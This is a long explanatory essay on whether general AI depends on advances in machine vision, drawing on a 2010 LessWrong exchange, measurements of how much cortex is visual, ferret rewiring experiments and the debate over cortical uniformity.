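# Is a breakthrough in machine vision needed for general AI? The argument from the visual cortex

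## The claim and what it would mean for vision to be a prerequisite

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system with roughly the range and level of a capable adult's cognitive abilities. People who forecast its arrival often ask which problems researchers must solve first. Machine vision, the ability of a computer to make sense of images, has long been a candidate because a large part of the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, processes signals from the eyes. A machine that sees badly would therefore seem to lack a large part of what a brain does. Other people draw nearly the opposite forecast from the same anatomy. They argue that if seeing is that much of the brain's work, a machine that sees well can already do most of what general AI requires.

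### An exchange from 2010

Both views appear in a handful of comments on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The comments respond to a post on another subject, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, in which multifoliaterose (2010) complained that grand claims by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the site, put clever people off thinking about human extinction. One commenter agreed with most of Yudkowsky's case but could not accept that AGI was decades away "as opposed to a century or two". When someone asked why it should take so long, the commenter listed technologies that look easier than AGI but still look decades off, including spinal cord repair, useful quantum computers and artificial vision. The commenter added that vision was arguably a sub-problem of AGI, which researchers would have to solve as part of solving AGI.

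Another commenter went further, citing Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In Daniel Crevier's history *AI*, Minsky recalled that after David Marr, the most admired theorist of vision of his day, joined his team, the group became famous but got few results. Its programs for finding edges in pictures ended up slightly worse than the ones it had before Marr came, and Minsky estimated that the group had lost twenty years. The commenter concluded that timelines for AI should run to centuries, because finding edges is a tiny part of vision, vision is a tiny part of intelligence, and the leading people in the field had worked on finding edges for two decades without making progress.

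A third commenter objected to nearly every step. They said that finding edges was easy, and that recognising objects was hard, but that field had proper benchmarks and programs already matched people on quick recognition tasks. They also rejected the idea that vision was a tiny part of intelligence, calling it "the single largest functional component of the cortex, by far". They argued that since the cortex used the same basic method everywhere, understanding vision in detail would be a good step towards understanding the rest. They also claimed that the higher visual areas let people picture things in their minds, and that all scientific discovery depends on this ability.

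The next reply disputed the claimed progress, citing an HP web camera that detected white faces but missed black ones. It still conceded that vision was a large part of intelligence and that the cortex used one method throughout, so agreement about the brain did not settle the forecast. A comment thread is poor evidence about brains and a poor basis for a timeline, but this one covers the whole dispute in a few hundred words.

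### From the eye to the cortex

The cortex (strictly the neocortex) is a sheet of nerve cells, or neurons, a few millimetres thick. Neuroscientists divide it into areas by where each area's input comes from and what the area seems to do. The visual cortex is the set of areas that mainly process signals from the eyes. Estimates of its share of the cortex vary with which areas researchers count as visual.

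*Part 0* (2019), a blog introduction to the subject, traces the route of a visual signal. Light falls on the rods and cones at the back of the eye, which pass signals to retinal ganglion cells. These respond to contrast, the difference in light between neighbouring spots. They feed the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, which feeds the visual cortex, where cells respond to lines and edges. From there the route splits into a ventral or "what" stream, which processes the identity of things, and a dorsal or "where" stream, which processes their position. *Part 0* describes what happens after that as "unclear". Some signals from the eye go instead to circuits that set the width of the pupil, steer the head or signal to the body whether it is night.

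Visual signals first reach the cortex in V1. *Novel neural circuit mechanism for visual edge detection* describes V1 as a kind of map, in which neighbouring patches of cortex handle neighbouring patches of the image. Each patch of cortex contains thousands of neurons, which differ in the slope of the edges they respond to and in whether they pick up fine or coarse detail. No neuron in V1 responds to a chair as such. Neurons that do are in later areas, which combine the outputs of earlier ones over larger and larger parts of the image.

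Marr's theory gives a similar sequence for what a seeing system has to compute. Hennig's University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *Vision Part 4*, list its three stages. The system first makes a "primal sketch" of edges and regions. It then works out the depth and tilt of surfaces as the viewer sees them, and finally builds a three-dimensional model of the object that holds from any angle. The edge-finders in Minsky's complaint belong to the primal sketch, so the twenty lost years were spent on the first of the three stages.

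### What a neural network does

Most current machine vision runs on neural networks, which borrow loosely from this picture. A network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights determine what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit receives the brightness of six dots in a picture, three on the left and three on the right, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The left dots have a weight of +1, the right dots have a weight of −1, and b is zero. On an evenly white patch, the unit computes 3 − 3 = 0. On a patch that is white on the left and black on the right, it computes 3 − 0 = 3. The unit detects vertical edges that are brighter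 on the left than on the right, which is crudely what many V1 cells do.

Engineers stack such units in layers. Units in the next layer take edges as their input and can respond to corners or textures, and units further up can respond to wheels or faces. A training program sets the weights. It shows the network examples, measures how wrong its answers are, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The usual version of this procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. It works the same way whether the numbers it processes began as pixels, sound or text.

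The six-dot detector also shows why the LessWrong commenters could disagree about whether edges are easy. When pointed at a tree, it fires on every ridge in the bark, and it may respond less strongly to the edge a person cares about, between the trunk and the background. The pessimist concluded that even the first stage of vision lacked a useful definition. The reply was that this is a problem of scale: the eye and V1 work at several levels of detail at once, the bark shows up in the fine ones and the outline of the trunk in the coarse ones, and later layers sort out which matters. That reply is right about the filters, but it leaves the difficulty to the later layers, which still have to learn what a trunk is.

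### The argument in five steps

Put together from its scattered pieces, the case that general AI must wait for vision runs as follows.

1. Much of the human cortex is visual.
2. The whole cortex uses essentially one learning method, applied to different inputs.
3. Human thought reuses the visual machinery, for instance when people picture a mechanism or a diagram.
4. Machines do not yet see well.
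5. So general AI waits on vision.

The claim in step 2 is called cortical uniformity. LessWrong writers have discussed it for years. Byrnes (2020) returned to it in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, pointing to a 2015 discussion by Jacob Cannell, but later added a warning that the post contains mistakes.

If uniformity is true, and machines will become intelligent by a method like the cortex's, then poor machine vision is a sign that nobody has found the method, as the pessimist infers, because the method would have produced good vision if given images. By the same reasoning, good machine vision would be a sign that somebody has found it, and that hearing, language and planning need only other inputs and more computing power. Steps 1 and 2 determine how much we can infer about the rest of intelligence from a fact about vision, and step 4 supplies that fact. If step 4 were changed to "machines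 now see well", the conclusion would change from "general AI is far off" to "general AI is close".

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a later LessWrong essay, drew that second conclusion explicitly. It took the sudden success of neural networks on benchmarks in vision, speech and language as proof that simple designs plus a universal learning method are "a path (and perhaps the only viable path) to AGI". It added that some networks form internal representations like those in the matching regions of cortex. The benchmarks could not prove this conclusion, because a network might recognise photographs by a method that does not carry over to planning a journey. The pessimist's version has the same weakness, since a machine might also learn to reason well by a method that never produced good vision. Both inferences assume that the machine resembles the brain in the relevant way.

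Uniformity also weakens the argument that general AI is centuries away. That estimate treats vision as one small item on a list of separate problems, so twenty years lost on part of it implies a very long time for the whole list. If one method serves for everything, the problems aren't separate, and whoever gets vision right may get much else with it. Someone who accepts uniformity, as the pessimistic side of the exchange did, can still think the method will be very hard to find, but can't calculate the number of centuries by multiplying.

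There is also a gap between steps 2 and 5. If the whole cortex uses one method, researchers could in principle discover it by working on hearing, touch or language instead of vision. Step 1 makes vision a large and perhaps convenient place to look, but not a necessary one. Only step 3 gives sight a special role, because a system that reasons by picturing things would need something like a visual system even if its designers had found the learning method elsewhere. In the 2010 thread, step 3 took its most sweeping form, that all scientific discovery depends on visualization. Evidence from people who have never seen can test that claim directly.

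### Four meanings of "prerequisite"

"General AI needs vision" can express at least four different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

Vision may be *required by definition*. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a definition of AGI, which Khoja helped to write, that scores a system on ten equally weighted human abilities. Visual processing is one of the ten, so a system without sight could score at most 90%, and the article's forecast concerns a score above 95%. Under this definition, AGI without sight is impossible, whatever experiments show. But the requirement comes from the choice of definition, and a different definition could remove it. This one also has the awkward implication that a blind professor, tested in the same way, would fall short of general intelligence. And it doesn't require vision to come first, since a laboratory could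 add visual processing last, to a system that already did everything else.

Vision may be *required for learning*, meaning that a system cannot acquire general ability without visual experience. Someone might hold, for example, that a program trained only on text does not really know what "behind" means, because the meaning comes from scenes in which one thing hides another. Philosophers and AI researchers call this link between words and things grounding. A person who goes blind at forty keeps what they learned by seeing, so a machine could meet this requirement during training and then work without a camera. One person or system with general ability and no visual experience would refute the strict form of the claim.

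Vision is *required in use* if other abilities fail without it. An AI system that does office work may understand a company's accounts and still make a mistake because it misreads a chart containing a figure it needs. How much vision is required depends on the task. A lawyer's research assistant may need very little, while a repair robot may need a great deal. It also depends on whether someone can supply the same information in words. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did better on picture puzzles when they received a text description.

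Finally, vision may be *required first in research*, meaning that people must solve vision to find the idea that makes general AI possible. A laboratory would be acting on this belief if it spent its money on modelling the visual cortex because it expected to find the general learning method there and nowhere else. The LessWrong commenter who defended the cortex held a milder version, in which vision is a good place to start. The strict version is about how people discover the idea, so the finished machine might not see. The strict version would be false if the idea came from work on something else.

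The commenter who called vision a sub-problem of AGI did not say which of these they meant, and the phrase fits several. The difference matters a lot for a forecast. If a system needs vision to learn, weak vision blocks general AI until someone improves it. If it needs vision only in use, weak vision limits some of what the system can do, and the rest may still arrive on time.

### Prerequisite and measure

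A forecaster can also use vision to measure progress in AI without thinking it a prerequisite of any kind. The pessimist who quoted Minsky did this when he judged the speed of AI research in general from twenty bad years in vision. Some other hard problem would have served as well. Similarly, one could compare the computing power a vision program uses with that of the brain tissue that does the same job, and scale up to the whole brain.

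Vision could be a good measure of progress toward general AI without being a prerequisite for it, if sight and reasoning both improve with computing power and neither depends on the other. It could also be a prerequisite but a bad measure. If machines must see before they can reason, but seeing turns out to be the easy part, even perfect machine vision would not help us predict when general AI will arrive. Evidence that vision tracks progress therefore doesn't establish that general AI requires it, but people who cite the size of the visual cortex often conflate the two claims.

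### What would count as a breakthrough

Even if general AI needs better vision, it may not need a breakthrough in vision. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into three levels by size. The smallest is "business-as-usual" research and engineering, in which laboratories collect better data, train larger models and fix what fails. The next is the "standard breakthrough", which they compare in size to OpenAI's 2024 work on the first reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The largest is the "paradigm shift", which reshapes the whole field. Their example is the pretrained Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which learns from a vast body of text before being adapted to particular tasks.

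On this scale, a breakthrough is any advance at least as large as the reasoning models. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gap in vision, and reserved the word "breakthrough" for another missing ability, continual learning from experience. Yann LeCun, whom they cite for the opposing view, has argued that machines may need more fundamental advances to understand how the physical world behaves.

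The scale is rough, and it is easier to apply to past advances than to current ones. People can see how much the Transformer changed, but a researcher in the middle of a run of small improvements can't be sure whether the next one will be small. The scale also sorts advances only by size, not by where they come from. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress in AI to improve vision along with much else. A new training method that came out of work on mathematics could improve machine vision more than a decade of work on images. In that case, better vision would have depended on a breakthrough outside machine vision.

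## How much of the cortex is visual and what that proves

To measure how much of the cortex is visual, researchers build a computer model of a brain from scans. The model follows every fold, so they can measure the area of any patch, including those hidden in the grooves. Van Essen, in *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, did this in 2002 for the right half of one human brain and one macaque monkey brain.

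Areas that are mainly visual cover about 27% of the human cortex, or roughly 257 of its 950 square centimetres. Hearing takes up 8%, touch 7% and the control of movement 7%, so vision has more area than all three combined. The remaining half consists largely of areas for thought, emotion and language. The LessWrong commenter who called vision the largest functional component of the cortex was therefore right, at least in comparison with the other senses.

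In the macaque, vision takes up 52% of the cortical surface, touch 10%, movement 8%, hearing 3% and smell 1%. That leaves only a quarter for everything else.

### How an area comes to count as visual

Anatomists use four kinds of evidence to mark out a visual area: how the tissue looks under a microscope, which other areas it connects to, whether it contains a map of the visual field, and what its cells respond to. In monkeys, they can record from single cells and trace connections directly. Van Essen based the human map mainly on other laboratories' brain scans, which show where activity rises during a task, and called its assignments provisional.

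The four kinds of evidence do not always agree. Van Essen overlaid ten published maps of macaque visual cortex and found that they agreed on only a minority of the areas. He thought a cautious anatomist could defend about two dozen visual areas and a generous one at least three dozen. The borders between the senses are also blurred, because cells with different functions mix there. The macaque figure rests on an older scheme that counted two areas in the frontal lobe as visual, one of which helps to steer the eyes. Someone else might classify those as areas for attention or planning. V1 can also be twice as large in one animal as in another of the same species, so a percentage from a single brain is only a rough estimate for the species.

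### Why the quoted figures differ

People often say that half the human brain, or half the cortex, is for seeing. Homman-Ludiye and Bourne (2014), in *Mapping arealisation of the visual cortex of non-primate species*, put the visual share of the neocortical surface at approximately 50% for primates, "including humans". That is close to Van Essen's figure for the macaque and nearly double his figure for humans.

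A looser test for "visual" also raises the estimate. Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022), in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, looked for all parts of the human cortex that contain an orderly map of a sense or of the body. Volunteers lay in a scanner and stared at a fixed point while a wedge-shaped pattern rotated around it. If a patch of cortex became active each time the wedge reached a certain angle, and neighbouring patches responded to neighbouring angles, the researchers counted the area as a visual map. They used sounds of rising and falling pitch to find maps for hearing, and small movements of body parts from face to foot to find maps of the body.

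Sereno and colleagues found 117 mapped regions on each side of the brain, which together covered 47% of the neocortex. Only 57 of these regions are visual. The 47% also includes regions for hearing, touch and movement, so it is not vision's share. Some of the visual regions are in the frontal lobe, and a few also respond to touch. Sereno and colleagues add that simple experiments like these mix up two kinds of map, one of where light falls on the eye and one of where the person is paying attention. A region could therefore be counted as visual because it directs attention.

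Counting neurons instead of area changes the result again, mostly for V1. In the primates studied, V1 has the highest density of neurons in the cortex, according to *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates*. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) found about 675 million neurons in a chimpanzee's V1 on each side of the brain. *Predicting visual acuity from the structure of visual cortex* (Srinivasan, Carlo and Stevens, 2015) confirmed a disputed finding from 1980 that a square millimetre of visual cortex has 2.5 times as many neurons beneath it in primates as in other mammals.

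A rough calculation for the human brain shows how much the counting rule matters. V1 covers 21 cm² of Van Essen's 950, which is 2.2%. Suppose that V1 has 2.5 times as many neurons per square centimetre as the rest of the cortex. For every 100 cm² of cortex, V1 then counts as 2.2 × 2.5 = 5.5 units of neurons and the rest as 97.8, so V1's share of the neurons is

5.5 / (5.5 + 97.8) ≈ 5.3%.

The other visual areas add 27 − 2.2 = 24.8 units, which brings the total for all visual areas to 30.3 / 103.3, or about 29%. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain and 16 billion for the cortex. The visual areas would then have about 4.7 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

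| What is counted | Visual share |
|---|---|
| V1 only, by cortical surface | 2.2% |
| V1 only, by neurons in the cortex | about 5% |
| All mainly visual areas, by cortical surface | 27% |
| All mainly visual areas, by neurons in the cortex | about 29% |
| All mainly visual areas, by neurons in the whole brain | about 5% |

The factor of 2.5 is an assumption, but the chimpanzee counts make it plausible. They imply about 230,000 neurons under each square millimetre of V1, while the average for the human cortex, from the figures above, is about 84,000. Human V1 may be sparser than a chimpanzee's, in which case the 5% for V1 is too high. The calculation also assumes that neurons are spread evenly across the rest of the cortex, but Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, found two zones with different distributions of neurons. None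 of this would change the 29% much, since V1 is less than a tenth of human visual cortex.

Two people can say that vision takes up different shares of the same brain, one a twentieth and the other more than a quarter, and both can be right.

### The monkey has the larger share

The visual share of cortex is nearly twice as large in macaques as in people, so a larger share does not by itself mean more general intelligence. For V1 alone, the macaque's share is about six times ours (13% against 2.2%), and this comparison is safer because anatomists can see V1's border in the tissue. The human total could still rise, since Van Essen allowed that human visual cortex might extend further forward in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, than anyone had recognised. But anatomists would have to find almost as much visual cortex again as they have already found just to match the macaque's 52%.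 *Evolution of cortical geometry and its link to function, behaviour and ecology* adds further support, reporting that along the line that led to humans, the primary sensory areas shrank relative to regions that belong to no single sense.

The percentage of the cortex that is visual is therefore not, by itself, evidence that intelligence needs vision. The claim could still be true, because an indispensable part can take up a smaller share of a bigger brain.

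Fossils give the size argument better support. In *Fossil evidence favors a role for vision in the modular evolution*, Kay, Organ and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the shape of the brain from the inside of the skull. Their sample covered 137 living and extinct species of primates and close relatives, the Helena Independent Record reported. They found that the frontal lobe only kept pace with the brain as a whole, although people often credit it with the growth of the primate brain because they associate it with reasoning. "The proportion of the frontal lobe is a constant," Kay says in *Fossil study finds that vision—not the ‘thinking’ frontal lobe* (Kossakovski, 2026), an article from Duke University. The regions behind the frontal lobe grew much faster, on the branches of the family tree where the hole for the optic nerve also grew.

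If that is right, eyesight is a large part of why primates have a large cortex. But the rapid growth happened in tarsiers, small night hunters with enormous eyes, as well as in the group containing monkeys, apes and humans. Tarsiers have nothing like human reasoning, so this kind of expansion is not enough to produce it. The expansion may still have been a necessary step, but the fossils can't show whether it was. Skulls also show only a brain's outline, not what each region did, and the regions that grew include areas for hearing and touch.

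Comparing species has a more general problem. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (Song, Heldstab and colleagues, 2026) reports that brain size predicts cognitive, sensory and motor abilities in primates about equally well, and that cognition evolved closely together with the other two. When all three increase together, we can't tell from brain sizes which of them depends on which.

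### The cerebellum has more neurons

The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain below the cortex, is a harder case for anyone who infers importance from size. The brain has 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion are in the cortex. Most of the other 70 billion are in the cerebellum, since *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the cortex and cerebellum together contain the vast majority of the brain's neurons. Three studies give average counts for the cortex of between about 10 and 21 billion, but even the highest is far below the count for the cerebellum. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the whole cortex and more than ten times as many as the visual cortex. Yet hardly anyone calls it the seat of general intelligence or argues that general AI requires an artificial cerebellum first.

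Elephants are a starker example. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, and found 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. They suggest that the surplus may be related to specialised senses and movements.

The elephant has at most about 6 billion neurons outside its cerebellum, fewer than the human cortex alone, which is consistent with the view that cortical neurons are the ones that matter. But accepting this view means giving up the inference from size, because it weights tissue by what the tissue does, whereas the argument depends on using the size of the visual cortex to show how much vision matters to intelligence.

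### More visual cortex in absolute terms

The best reply to the macaque comparison is that percentages are the wrong measure, because humans have a smaller visual share of a much larger cortex. Van Essen's text gives an area of 12.6 cm² for the macaque, which appears to belong to V1. If so, since V1 is 13% of the hemisphere, the whole hemisphere covers 12.6 / 0.13, or about 97 cm², and its visual part about 50 cm². Human visual cortex covers some 257 cm², five times as much.

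Nearly all of that growth was in areas beyond V1, which is less than twice as large in people as in macaques. *Mapping visual cortex in monkeys and humans using surface-based atlases* (2001) placed the greatest expansion outside the visual maps then known, especially in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the head. A later paper in *PNAS*, *Expansion of a conserved architecture* (2025), attributes most of the difference to growth in maps that macaques also have, rather than to new ones. The later maps in the parietal lobe grew the most, and the differences in relative size were already present in newborn babies. In pooled data from earlier brain-scanning studies, the areas that had grown most were the ones active during advanced cognitive tasks beyond vision.

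On this view, the later visual areas matter to intelligence because they also serve memory, tool use and reading. Sereno and colleagues tested part of this in three experiments, subtracting the brain activity during a control task from the activity during the main task. In one, people with their eyes closed imagined finding their way through familiar places, and the control was imagining standing still. In another, people read short paragraphs, and the control was moving their eyes in the same way over Hindi text in characters they did not know. The third compared a picture story with scrambled versions of its scenes. In all three, well over half of the remaining activity was in regions with visual or auditory maps.

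This is good evidence that "visual" areas do more than process input from the eyes, and it supports the claim that human thought reuses visual machinery. It is weaker evidence that thought needs sight, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, and two of the three tasks used the eyes. The result also weakens the original measurement. If a parietal area tracks where things are, whether a person sees, hears or imagines them, then calling it visual overstates how much of the cortex is specific to vision. In people born blind, some of this tissue takes on other functions.

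The reply from absolute area has a second weakness. By the same arithmetic, the part of the cortex that is not mainly visual covers about 47 cm² in the macaque and about 693 cm² in the human, nearly fifteen times as much. The whole brain has 6.4 billion neurons in the macaque and at least 87 billion in the human, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. If absolute increase is what counts, the non-visual cortex is a better candidate to explain what people can do and macaques can't.

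### Size as a measure of cost

The size of the visual cortex does show that vision uses a lot of a brain's limited resources. Neurons need energy, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that limits on energy presumably keep other primates from having more neurons than the great apes do. An animal that uses a quarter or half of its cortex for seeing has less left for anything else, so good eyesight must have been very useful to it. Kay guesses that the benefits were more efficient foraging and more complex social communication.

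The large share of cortex devoted to vision does not show that intelligence requires sight. The area a sense takes up depends partly on the kind of data its organ delivers. The retina is a two-dimensional sheet of receptors, while the receptors of the inner ear essentially form a line about 3,500 positions long. Sereno and colleagues think this may be one reason why auditory areas are smaller than visual ones. Most people learn language through hearing, which takes up less than a third as much human cortex as vision, but that does not make language less than a third as important to human intelligence. If the whole cortex uses one learning method, area may be even weaker evidence that sight is special, because a larger area could simply mean more data for the same method to handle. The size of the visual cortex is a reason to expect that machines will need a lot of computing to see well, but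 not a reason to think that a system without sight would reason badly.

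## Whether the cortex uses one method everywhere

The hypothesis of cortical uniformity goes back to the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s, while recording from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, he found that the neurons form columns, in which cells stacked one above another respond to much the same thing. In 1978 he proposed that "the processing function of neocortical modules is qualitatively similar in all neocortical regions". On this view, an area is motor or sensory because of where its signals come from and where they go, not because of anything in the area itself. Working out how the local circuit operates in one place would therefore teach us a great deal about the whole cortex.

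AI researchers encountered a stronger version of the idea. In his book *On Intelligence* (2004), Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the Palm handheld computers, called Mountcastle's article the Rosetta stone of neuroscience and credited him with the claim that all cortical regions perform a common algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that Mountcastle wrote only of a similar processing function. Mountcastle also distinguished his idea from Karl Lashley's view that one part of the cortex can do the work of another.

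Someone who calls the cortex uniform may mean that its local wiring is the same everywhere, that its areas perform the same computation, or that they learn by the same rule. For AI, the learning rule matters most. In a trained neural network, a unit that detects edges and a unit that detects faces compute different things, but the same training program set the weights of both. Similarly, areas of the cortex could compute different things because one learning rule shaped them on different inputs.

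If the cortex uses one method everywhere, researchers who found it by studying vision could use it to work on hearing and perhaps planning. The case for starting with vision was practical. Experimenters can control exactly what image reaches an eye, and they already knew more about the visual areas than about most others. The hypothesis itself doesn't favour vision, and Mountcastle came to it by studying touch.

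### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT, which rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. In a normal ferret, signals from the ear pass through a relay called the medial geniculate nucleus to the primary auditory cortex, or A1. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the method to Schneider, who found that if he destroyed one of the usual targets of a newborn hamster's optic fibres, the fibres grew into relays that normally receive few or none. Sur in ferrets and Frost in hamsters also cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory relay, and fibres from the eye then took over that relay.

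The surgeons did not operate on the cortex. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports that the primary auditory cortex (A1) kept its usual connections from the auditory relay in the thalamus. But A1 received visual signals as it developed.

Roe, Pallas and colleagues recorded from single cells in the rewired A1 and found that the cells responded to visual patterns (*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, 1992). They also found that the cells formed a map of visual space (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). The map is surprising because A1 normally maps the line of receptors in the inner ear, not a two-dimensional sheet like the retina.

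Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, then compared the rewired area with V1. In V1, neighbouring cells prefer edges of similar slope. Around some points, called pinwheels, the preferred slopes are arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Sharma and colleagues showed the ferrets striped patterns and imaged the activity in the cortex. They also injected a dye at single points to see which other patches of cortex were connected to them.

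| | Normal A1 | Rewired A1 | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaged response to stripes | none | yes | yes |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | none | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Average firing rate of recorded cells, per second | not measured | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Connected patches around one injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Single cells in the rewired A1 were as selective for orientation as cells in V1. The map they formed was cruder, with a quarter as many pinwheels and larger, less regular patches. The pinwheel comparison comes from only four rewired ferrets and three normal ones.

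A second study from Sur's laboratory, also published in 2000, tested what the ferrets could do with this cortex. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other after a sound. They also destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, so that light from part of the visual field could reach the cortex only through the auditory pathway. When a light appeared in that part of the field, the ferrets responded as they did to other lights. This went against the assumption of many neuroscientists that each sensory area has a fixed label, which would mean that any activity in A1 should be heard as sound. Georgia State University's account of the work illustrates the assumption with the flashes of light people see when they press on a closed eyelid.

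When the researchers then destroyed the rewired A1, the ferrets largely lost the ability to detect those lights, though they still responded to sounds. This is strong evidence that the ferrets were using the rewired cortex to see. They could tell coarse stripes from finer ones, but their eyesight through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

In the reverse experiment, Izraeli et al. (2002) removed the eyes of hamsters and got sound to activate the brain's visual targets. Sur concluded from the ferrets that other areas could "in principle, but not in practice" take over from a lost visual cortex, as he told Reuters, according to Bioprocess Online's *Ferrets Provide Information on Plasticity of the Developing Brain* (2000).

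### Other explanations for the ferrets

One could explain these results without a general learning rule. The genes might contain ready-made programmes for vision and hearing, and the type of incoming signal might determine which one a patch of cortex follows. Stem cells similarly turn into skin or muscle depending on their surroundings. The crude map counts somewhat against this explanation, since a ready-made visual programme should have produced a better one, but traces of the auditory programme might have degraded the map.

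Later work at MIT found that fibres from the eye use a chemical gradient in the auditory relay to arrange themselves in order, much as they do in their normal targets. Part of the map may therefore come from chemistry that the two pathways share, and only part from learning.

Makin and Krakauer (2023) make a broader objection in *Against cortical reorganisation*. They think a brain area never "takes over" a new function after blindness, amputation or a stroke, as neuroscientists often say it does. They say that to count as reorganised, an area would have to receive a new input and perform a computation it does not perform in normal animals, and both would have to matter for behaviour.

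Makin and Krakauer think the cortex adapts by making stronger use of abilities it already has, as an experiment on mice illustrates. A mouse has a patch of cortex for each whisker. When researchers destroyed one patch with a small stroke, neighboring cells did not switch to that patch's whisker. Some of them had already responded to it, and these responses grew stronger, but only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers and forced the mouse to rely on that one. Makin and Krakauer interpret changes in blind people's visual cortex, including its responses to language, in a similar way.

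The ferrets are the hardest case for Makin and Krakauer. The surgery gave A1 a new input, and the slope-selective cells look like a new computation. Makin and Krakauer argue that the ferrets' behaviour did not depend on the new map, because a ferret can detect a light without knowing the slope of anything. A1 could have detected the light with the same general-purpose processing that it uses to detect a sound. The tests with stripes make this harder to maintain, because telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than noticing that something is there. But those tests didn't require the ferrets to tell one slope from another, so nobody has shown that they used slope selectivity, the most V1-like feature of their auditory cortex.

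This criticism is compatible with much of Mountcastle's idea. If A1 can process light because it already performs a general operation on any input, then A1 and V1 share that operation. Makin and Krakauer quote Sur's own group as concluding much the same, that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on any input. Makin and Krakauer disagree with the stronger versions of uniformity about the rest of the cortex, where they think genes limit what each area can do at every age, including before birth.

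The ferret surgery is seriously limited as evidence about AI because it exchanged one sense for another at the first stage of processing and didn't turn a sensory area into one for planning or grammar. Even if the experiments show exactly what their supporters claim, a researcher who understood V1 completely would have good reason to expect success with the early stages of hearing and touch, but much weaker reason to expect it with reasoning.

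### The case for many methods

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, doubted that the cortex uses a single method. They wrote that after nearly four decades, researchers still had not agreed on whether it repeats one standard circuit. They proposed instead that it contains different building blocks, each suited to some elementary operation, which the brain combines in many ways.

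In the New York Times article *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, Marcus explained the idea by comparing the cortex to a field-programmable gate array, a computer chip with many small blocks that engineers can configure separately. One block might do arithmetic, another process signals and a third look things up in a table. An engineer who worked out what one block did would not know what the others did, even if they all looked alike under a microscope. If the cortex is like such a chip, the similar appearance of its areas is poor evidence that they perform similar computations.

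An engineer configures the blocks on a chip, but the comparison doesn't show what configures them in the brain. It could be genes, in which case AI researchers would have to work out each block separately, and vision would be one project among many. It could also be a single learning rule that gives each block a job suited to its inputs. In that case, the optimists would still be right about AI even though Marcus and colleagues were right about the computations.

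They also saw little evidence that uniform designs could explain what even a simple mammal's cortex does, let alone language and abstract thought. This part of the case is much weaker now. A Transformer language model is a stack of nearly identical blocks that learn to do different things during training. This shows that a uniform design can learn to use language, though not that the cortex is uniform.

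Neuroscientists have not settled whether the cortex uses one method everywhere. In *Where are the cores in this thing?*, Gardner (2022) asked whether brains contain a small number of standard circuit computations and concluded that the data to answer this do not exist yet. *The neuroscience of transformers* offers a new but speculative candidate, in which each small region of cortex works like one block of a Transformer.

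### Programmes that started with vision

Some researchers worked on the assumption that the cortex is uniform long before anyone had confirmed it. In 2006, Tomaso Poggio of MIT argued that the visual cortex may well be a good proxy for the rest of the cortex, and even for intelligence itself. He thought the field was on the verge of a first quantitative theory of the visual cortex. His evidence was a model of the ventral or "what" stream. The model covered only the first pass of signals upwards from the eye, but it performed as well as people on some difficult recognition tasks and beat the computer vision systems of the day.

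A year later at Google, Dean and Carroll (2007), in *On the Prospects for Building a Working Model of the Visual Cortex*, proposed combining machine vision, ideas from neuroscience and large numbers of computers. They admitted that others had made such claims before, but thought their use of time was new. A program that learns from unlabelled photographs has little evidence that two pictures show the same dog. In a video, one frame usually shows the same things as the frame before, so the program can treat neighbouring frames as examples of the same thing without labels. Dean later co-wrote *The atoms of neural computation*, the 2014 paper that questioned whether the cortex has a single method.

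Hawkins founded a company, Numenta, to build software based on his reading of Mountcastle. Its programs learn sequences and predict what comes next. People used them mainly to spot unusual events in streams of data, and they never became a leading method in vision or language.

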